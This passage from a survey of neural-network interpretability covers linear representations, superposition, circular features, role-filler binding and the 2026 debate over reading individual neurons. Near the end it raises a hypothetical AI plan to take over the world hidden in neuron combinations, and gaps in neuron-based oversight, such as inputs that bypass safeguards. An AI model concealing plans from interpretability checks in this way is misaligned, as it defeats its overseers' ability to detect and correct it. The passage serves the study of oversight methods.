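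Linear representations suit the way networks compute. A layer begins by taking dot products, so a neuron in the next layer needs only one step to detect a feature stored as a direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a conclusion similar to Liu and colleagues' by a theoretical argument, and adds that the linear structure does not depend on the architecture.

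The linear representation hypothesis has several versions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that researchers do not all mean the same thing by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong version holds that every feature is a direction. A single feature with another form refutes this, and researchers have found several. The weak version, that only some features are directions, is much safer but nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". A causal version concerns pairs of opposites, such as a masculine noun and its feminine counterpart. It requires that the pairs differ along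 a shared direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

Lee and colleagues propose testing one feature at a time. Researchers making a claim should state the model, layer, feature, data and acceptable error, and whether the model uses the feature or a probe can merely detect it. These details can reverse a result. In a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at telling whether it was "mine" or "yours", because the network represented pieces relative to the player whose turn it was. Results also depend on the data. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of analogies but less than 30% of a larger one.

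Nobody yet knows why some features are linear and others are not. The relation between a country and its capital looks linear in language models, but the relation between a company and its chief executive does not, possibly because the names of a company and its chief executive appear together less often in the training text. The other proofs, like Liu and colleagues' theorem, cover only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers.

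### More directions than dimensions

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs far more concepts than that. The network may get round this limit through superposition, by giving its features overlapping directions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so many features can fit with little overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

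Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that squeezes a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, h is the compressed activation, and a negative entry in b acts as a threshold. The experimenters chose how important each feature was and how often it was present. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

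In the pentagon, suppose the five directions have length 1 and sit 72 degrees apart, and each feature is either on or off. A feature's readout is the dot product of its direction with the activation. A feature counts as present if its readout is above 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees.

| Feature | Angle of its direction | Readout with feature 1 on | Readout with features 1 and 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|
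| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.5 |

With feature 1 on, the threshold gives the right result. The values for features 2 and 5 only reach it and those for features 3 and 4 are negative, so only feature 1 exceeds it. With features 1 and 3 on together, only feature 2 exceeds the threshold, even though it is off. A better decoding method would not help, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to (0.191, 0.588), which is 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. The activation is therefore the same as if feature 2 alone were on at 62% strength.

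The same thing happens with five of the ten pairs, the ones that are not neighbours on the pentagon. Neighbouring pairs don't have this problem. For example, when features 1 and 2 are on, their readouts are both 1.309 and the other three are negative.

Superposition therefore works only when features are rarely on at the same time. If each of five features is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in about 0.1% of inputs. This rises to about 8% if each is on 10% of the time, and to 81% if each is on half the time. As features become more common, the network does better to store two of them accurately and leave out the rest.

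The threshold also matters because without it every overlap adds error. When feature 1 is on in the pentagon, the squares of the other four readouts add up to 1.5, while not storing feature 1 at all would give an error of only 1. This is why a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the network as dividing a limited capacity among features. A feature that matters much more than the others gets its own dimension, and features share dimensions only when a little more capacity would be equally useful to each of them.

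How many features a network can represent depends on how it reads them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from being able to read them with a dot product, called a linear readout. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. About k log(m/k) dimensions are enough with the best possible decoder, but linear readouts need roughly k² log m, and adding a threshold does not help much. Going from 10 active features to 20 therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with the best decoder and quadruples them with linear readouts. The total number of features matters much less, because going from a thousand to a million only doubles log m.

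Superposition would be refuted for a given layer if a set of units no larger than the layer's number of dimensions accounted for everything the layer represents. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes they found were partly peculiar to their toy model, and researchers dispute whether trained networks use superposition at all.

### Why one neuron might respond to several things

People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as if they meant the same thing. Polysemanticity is an observation, that a neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Superposition is one explanation for it. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But there are other explanations:

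- **Features that do not line up with neurons.** Two neurons might represent French text as (1, 0.5) and questions as (0.5, 1). Each neuron responds to both, yet there are only two features in two dimensions. The probe (1.33, −0.67) gives 1 for French and 0 for questions, so it separates them exactly.
- **An unfamiliar concept.** A neuron that responds to bats, whales and people, but not to penguins or sharks, would seem to mix unrelated things to somebody who had no concept of a mammal.
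- **A nonlinear code.** The meaning might depend on the size of an activation or on a combination of neurons, as the letters of a word mean little separately.
- **An accident of training.** A network might settle on a mixed arrangement even when it has room for a clean one.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the features merely fail to line up with the neurons, a change of axes is enough, whereas superposition requires a longer list of directions. If the code is nonlinear, even a longer list may not be enough. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that treating features as single directions gives only a partial understanding of a ReLU network, because the network divides its space of activations into many regions and applies a different linear function in each. Accident is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gong, Lai and colleagues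 (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found patterns of interference between unrelated features that carry over from small models to larger ones.

### Circles and other curved features

Some concepts do not fit naturally on a line. The days of the week repeat, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models have features that need several dimensions. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, can vary independently, so a map of places could count as two separate features.

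*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* reports that some representations in language models are circular. Its method groups similar directions from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, and examines the shape of the activations in each group. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had similar circles for days and months.

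They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, which is strong evidence that the model computes with the circle. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle is not enough to do the computation.

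These circles show that not every feature is a single direction. They are still compatible with the broader claim that an activation is a sum of separate pieces, because each circle lies in a plane and planes can add up just as directions do. Other shapes in Lee and colleagues' survey include spirals for numbers and concentric layers for a token's position in a recurrent network.

A circle could be a continuous dial or just seven points. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for a dial, since "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the spaces between the days are mostly empty:

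- **Steering.** Moving an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed changed the model's behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between.
- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44–60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
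- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation inwards, towards the centre, instead of around the circle.
- **Ordinary text.** Across tens of thousands of web excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters once the experimenters subtracted the effect of the preceding text.

The evidence on steering is the weakest of these, because part of the effect came from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous properties such as colour or temperature. The seven weekday spokes in a plane look much like the pentagon with two more corners, but the arithmetic experiments show that, unlike in the pentagon, the order of the corners carries meaning.

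### Roles and fillers

Adding up directions also has trouble with word order. If a sentence's representation is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. Cognitive scientists know this as the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks solve it with products of vectors, an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each element of a structure, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The representation is

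E = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

where f⊗r is the table of products of every entry of f with every entry of r, and W and b rearrange the total into an ordinary activation.

In a small example that leaves out the verb, cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Each product has four entries, one for each pairing of a word with a role. "Cats chase dogs" gives 1 for cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object and 0 for the other two entries. "Dogs chase cats" gives the opposite pattern, so the representations differ.

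A network could also give every pairing its own unrelated direction, but a thousand words in ten roles would need 10,000 of them. Products need only 1,010 vectors, and they make a stricter prediction. If roles are positions counted from the left, the vectors for letter sequences have to satisfy

E(QMZ) − E(QS) + E(VS) = E(VMZ)

McCoy and colleagues trained a second model of this form to imitate a network's representations, then replaced the originals with the imitations. They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks still gave fully correct answers at least 97% of the time, on average, for every combination of task and architecture. As expected, the method failed when every letter had the same role. A scheme with 729 roles did worse than one with 21, so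 the success does not come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

The method also successfully imitated how seven language models represent the full stop after a list or sentence. That test relied on a separately trained decoder, so it does not show that the language models themselves use the structure. An experiment on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the model's own representations with imitations in arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks, and its behaviour remained largely the same. They could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

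This is good evidence that products of this kind are enough to describe the representations. It is weaker evidence about which roles the network uses, since the experimenters supplied the roles, and a richer scheme can always imitate a simpler one. The best test is generalisation. McCoy and colleagues' model could predict the representation of a sentence with "scientist" as its subject after training without any such sentences, which would not be possible if the network gave each pairing an arbitrary direction.

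### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, start from the properties that basic units ought to have. An activation should be a sum of at most K units from a long list, and different combinations should be impossible to confuse. They call units that meet these conditions representational atoms, and derive the requirement

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

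where μ is the largest overlap between any two units.

With ordinary dot products, the pentagon has μ = 0.809. This is below the limit of 1 for K = 1 but well above the limit of 1/3 for K = 2, which is consistent with the confusion when features 1 and 3 are on together. For K = 50 the limit is about 0.01, so overlaps have to be very small. Hu and colleagues use an adjusted dot product instead of the ordinary one, because a linear change of coordinates can change the ordinary angles between directions without changing what the network does.

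Candidate units are scored on fidelity, the share of variation in the activations that the units reproduce, and stability, how far the units satisfy the requirement. Neurons reproduce the activations perfectly but have low stability. Published sparse autoencoders are more stable but lose information. A new variant reproduced 86–97% of the variation with stability above 98%, in both language models and image generators. The more stable sets of units also tended to have clearer meanings, with a correlation of 0.71. The stability score ignores the worst overlaps, so some units may still be easy to confuse. Neither score measures whether the network uses the units.

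The atoms rarely match human concepts one to one. Hu and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a database of concepts that experts have broken down into small units of meaning. A single atom almost completely matched one of these units in only about 1% of cases, and most units needed more than six atoms. Combinations matched much better, although some improvement was inevitable because the researchers chose each combination for its fit. If the atoms are real, a network's basic units may be too fine for a person to name individually, and the concepts people can understand would be combinations of them.

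### What each form implies for extraction

| Form | What a method has to find | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | the inputs that activate each neuron | misses anything spread across neurons |
| Single directions | one vector per concept, usually from labelled examples | finds only concepts that somebody thought to label |
| Superposition | a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions, with thresholds | confuses features that are on together |
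| Circles and surfaces | a group of directions and the shape inside it | a fitted curve may pass through points the network never uses |
| Roles and fillers | vectors for the elements and for the positions | somebody has to guess the positions |
| Atoms | a list of directions with very little overlap | people then have to combine the atoms into concepts |

Reading a feature and changing it may also require different vectors. In the example of French text and questions, the probe (1.33, −0.67) measures how French an activation is without picking up questions. To make an activation more French, one has to add (1, 0.5), because adding the probe would also lower the reading for questions. Garg and colleagues show that, in general, a feature's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the directions themselves can be far from perpendicular to one another. A method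 that uses the same vector to read a feature and to change it may therefore do one of these badly.

When a method learns its own set of directions, a good reconstruction does not show that the set is the right one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a sparse autoencoder finds directions that reproduce the activations, but that this does not rule out another set that would do so equally well. Superposition also affects the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to understanding a whole network, because overlapping features can seem connected even when the connection has no useful function.

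## Can individual neurons be read directly?

Single neurons are the easiest form of representation to extract because the candidates are simply the network's neurons. To read one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, or ablate the neuron to see what changes. Interpretability researchers started with this approach, largely gave it up between 2020 and 2023, and partly returned to it in 2026.

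### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Some neurons are hard to read because they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020) responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores a feature across unrelated neurons and later neurons recover it. If so, a reader can learn almost nothing from the mixture of concepts in a neuron, since many other mixtures could have worked about as well.

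*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI, automated the search in GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. The researchers showed GPT-4, a much stronger model, passages marked with a neuron's activations and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. Using only that description, GPT-4 then guessed the neuron's activation at each token. Each description was scored by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Only about 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which the guesses account for about half of the variation in the real activations (0.7² = 0.49). A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 wrote a bad one.

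*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in the small language model it studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Much of the field then turned to directions learned by sparse autoencoders.

Interest has since revived, partly because researchers now have much better AI tools for studying neurons. They have also begun to look at a neuron's output as well as its inputs, which matters more in recent models because their neurons have a more complicated design. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, announced in November on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), that the site covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

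### What a modern neuron computes

Where a ReLU neuron takes one reading of its input, the gated neurons of most recent language models take two. If x is the token's vector as the MLP receives it, g and u are the neuron's two sets of incoming weights, and a is its activation, then

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smoothed version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The first reading, g·x, therefore works as a gate, and the second determines the sign of the activation a when the gate is open. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed by training.

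| Gate reading g·x | Second reading u·x | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | strong push along w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | strong push along −w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | weak push along −w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | weak push along w |

A gated neuron can thus have a strong effect in two opposite directions, and different inputs may trigger each. Researchers call the positive and negative signs of its activation the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

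*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds the word "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the vector −w, which corresponds to "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's inputs mix hacking with the Bible, but its output has one obvious function. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

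### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a behaviour through Llama 3.1 8B takes about as many neurons as it does directions of a sparse autoencoder. This is evidence that neurons are not too tangled to interpret, because if they were, tracing a behaviour through them should take many more units.

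Their main test was subject–verb agreement. Each item was a pair of sentence openings, such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Some openings had another noun between the subject and the missing verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

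Let D be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of D survived:

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit − D with nothing) / (D of the full model − D with nothing)

For example, suppose D is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with every unit at its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit working normally. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or about 0.94. They also ran the reverse test, disabling only the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour.

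Arora and colleagues changed two things about earlier comparisons. First, they used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output after the layer translates it back into the residual stream, where single entries have no special meaning. Second, they used RelP to estimate each unit's contribution to D. RelP replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match it on the sentence at hand. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and adds up the effects, which is slow and noisy. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness in a model with about 459,000 neurons. A neuron that matters at two tokens is counted twice in the 200.

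They also traced how the model answers questions that require it to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons mapped the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

This removes one of the main arguments for replacing neurons with learned directions. Neurons also give the activations exactly, while a sparse autoencoder only approximates them and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. But a small circuit may still be hard to read, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement might do something unrelated on other text, and the test would not show it.

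### The cat-and-car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence, including the 2020 article he co-wrote. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which can appear in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car.

The V shape fits more than the images that suggested it, which strengthens the argument. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the pointed front of a bullet train also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. That makes the V shape a better description than "cats and cars". Cammarata clarified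 on 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, so a later neuron can tell them apart only by combining this neuron's output with that of others.

Cammarata also rejects the old explanation that the network stores the car feature among its dog neurons. If it did, some later neuron should recover the car from the combination, and he found none that does. He also knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

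Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he and Olah first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements developed since, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks should have been the hardest to interpret if neurons mix concepts for lack of room, but their neurons instead covered broader concepts, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

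This is good evidence that InceptionV1's mixing of unrelated features was avoidable and that lack of space did not cause it. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of networks, and "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's judgement. It is also in some tension with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which the network packed unrelated features together when space was limited. The difference may be that those toy features had nothing in common by design, so the network had no broader concept to represent instead.

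### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata offers recursive generalisation as an alternative explanation for neurons that seem to do several things. During training, a neuron repeatedly branches out from what it already detects into something nearby. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the first and last would look unrelated to someone who hadn't seen the middle step. The idea goes back to a 2021 paper on image models that Cammarata co-wrote, but he had not watched neurons grow over training at the time. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, even its least readable neurons seemed to spread into nearby features.

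Superposition instead predicts that a neuron's meanings will usually be unrelated, because it works best for features that rarely occur together. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long commentary on the essay, quotes a case that at first looked like superposition. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr" in them, and translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr".

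When a neuron has generalised, a person can trace how the things it responds to are connected, which isn't possible with an arbitrary mixture. Even so, a series of reasonable steps can lead to something a reader would never guess. Calling a neuron that responds to "do it yourself" an "iy" neuron would accurately describe its origin but be useless for predicting what it does.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

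Cammarata then did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimated that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Some of the jobs are surprisingly specific, such as that of a neuron that responds to the vindication people feel when something cheap outperforms a pricier rival.

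Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate is less certain than the numbers suggest, because it depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so a strict count might give it three functions. His tools also reported unrelated functions for this neuron that turned out to be one, predicting that the next word is "boat". They missed this because they analyzed only the preceding text. In small samples that he studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations.

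### Describing a neuron well enough to predict it

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a more quantitative test, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers asked whether each neuron matters only when it fires strongly, whether it has few roles, and whether a short description can predict its behaviour.

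For the first of these, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, the typical probability given to the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence came when its activation was in its top or bottom 3%. Average loss can hide larger damage to particular abilities. They had a separate step for restoring the model's reasoning, using activations in which both of a neuron's readings are negative.

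Researchers counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier components made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most of the neurons they studied had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

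Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** From the description alone, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A model guessed the neuron's activation token by token from the description. Replacing the real activations with the guesses, where the neuron fires strongly, recovered 73% of the damage from switching it off, relative to the most that such a replacement could recover.
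- **Synthesis.** An agent used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because random text is an easy comparison. A vague description like "ships" would separate Titanic passages from most random passages. A detector that is 95% accurate also makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 passages out of 100,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It finds 95 of the 100 but also flags 4,995 others, so about 98% of the passages it flags are false positives. Simulation is a much harder test, since the description has to predict the strength of each activation, and the replacement has to work inside the model. The simulation result is far better than any reported in 2023, but it applies to the strong activations and still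 leaves about a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained.

### How many neurons a token needs

Results from one model may also not hold for others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation on 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the loss from rising more than the same 2.9%. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

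| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap comes from how they counted, because they left their model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Once inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons, and a ranking of all the neurons together still needed 12%. The router may also contribute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens, though inneratom-ai had not yet checked this on Goodfire's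 model.

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits, because a circuit for verb agreement only has to preserve a choice between two words, while the ablation has to preserve the whole prediction. But they show that a sparse set of neurons isn't necessarily readable. A person who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years to read the neurons for a single token in Gemma 3. AI agents could do it much faster, but somebody would then have to trust or check their summary.

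### What neurons add

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in an Anthropic research programme, approached the old objections by studying what neurons output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a neuron's fixed output vector as words and form a hypothesis about the concept it contributes. They tested these hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This helps explain how neurons can seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things and still be useful. A gated neuron adds the same vector, up to sign and strength, whatever made it fire. If the word "John" is useful in two very different contexts, one neuron can serve both without interfering with later computation. Many neurons that older work counted as polysemantic may be like this, though the test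 can only find concepts that the J-lens can express in words.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This addressed another objection, that representations change from layer to layer, so a description of a neuron in one layer would not help with the next. They partly agreed with the last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so someone could still read how the model recalls it.

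### What counts as one job

The case for reading individual neurons depends heavily on how loosely one defines a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought Cammarata's definition too loose and considered several of the essay's examples still polysemantic. A system called *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks the conditions that activate a neuron into small testable statements and clusters them. It might split one neuron into a cluster for causation and another for prepositions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the system found about five clusters per neuron. Cammarata might describe a neuron with five clusters as having one job with four offshoots.

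The published percentages therefore do not measure one thing:

| Source | Units | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | all neurons of GPT-2 XL | description predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | about 1.7% pass |
| Cammarata, according to Hindustan Times | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | one main meaning, judged with AI tools | about 70% |
| Cammarata | neuron poles of Qwen3-32B | one main job, offshoots allowed | about 90% |
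| *NeuronScope* | neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | number of distinct clusters | about 5 per neuron |

As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 70% figure is more informative because it comes from the same model as the 1.7%, so the increase can't be due only to a change of model. But the test also changed, from predicting numbers to naming a main meaning, and a neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first.

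Cammarata replies that the exact number doesn't matter much, and that the important question is why things share a neuron. This is reasonable, but his answer to that question relies on the same judgement, and an ingenious person can find a link between almost any two things. The best protection is to test whether the description predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs, including inputs on which it should not fire, as the V shape did for pool tables and snails.

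A related problem is that superposition predicts unrelated features will mostly appear as weak activations, as neighbouring features did in the pentagon example, so someone who looks only at strong activations would miss them. Anthropic ran into something like this in 2022, when it trained language models with an activation function meant to discourage superposition. Human raters more often found a clear meaning in the neurons at first glance, but the models needed an extra normalisation step to perform well, and the researchers suspected that this step let superposition back in through smaller activations. Tigges and colleagues can reply that weak activations contribute little to the loss, but the results from inneratom-ai make that less convincing for dense models, which need many more of their neurons.

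### What human raters found

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from AI judges, ablations and researchers' own audits. Studies with human raters were less favourable to neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored descriptions of neurons and of a sparse autoencoder's directions on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median learned direction scored 12. The model had only one layer, with 512 neurons, so these results may not apply to large models. If neurons become more specific as networks grow, we would expect them to look worst in a tiny model.

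In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested how scale affects the interpretability of units in vision models. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses on nine models, neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. None of the modern networks beat GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that newer architectures have made neurons cleaner, although the task differs from Cammarata's, since participants had to generalise from a few example images while he had days to investigate and could use AI tools. Having blind raters compare neurons with learned directions in the same large language model would be more informative. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the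 90% claim.

### Neurons in combination

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, knowing those meanings might not fully explain what the network is doing. Hindustan Times reports an example from Nanda in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both descriptions would be correct, but neither would include the plan. The 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, so nobody can rule out such a combination by inspecting pairs one at a time.

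Chris Potts of Stanford University similarly called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Cammarata expects combinations of neurons to become easier to interpret as more neurons have descriptions. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where each placed piece limits where the others can go, and suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts gives this some support, because the neurons that jointly recalled a fact were mostly about that fact. But they knew which fact to look for, while an overseer worried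 about a hidden plan does not know in advance which combination matters.

The inputs that worry an overseer may also be unusual. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation of familiar text is worth little if it fails in new situations, and suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text could miss any role the neuron plays only on such inputs.

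## Can readable units be extracted by training a second network?

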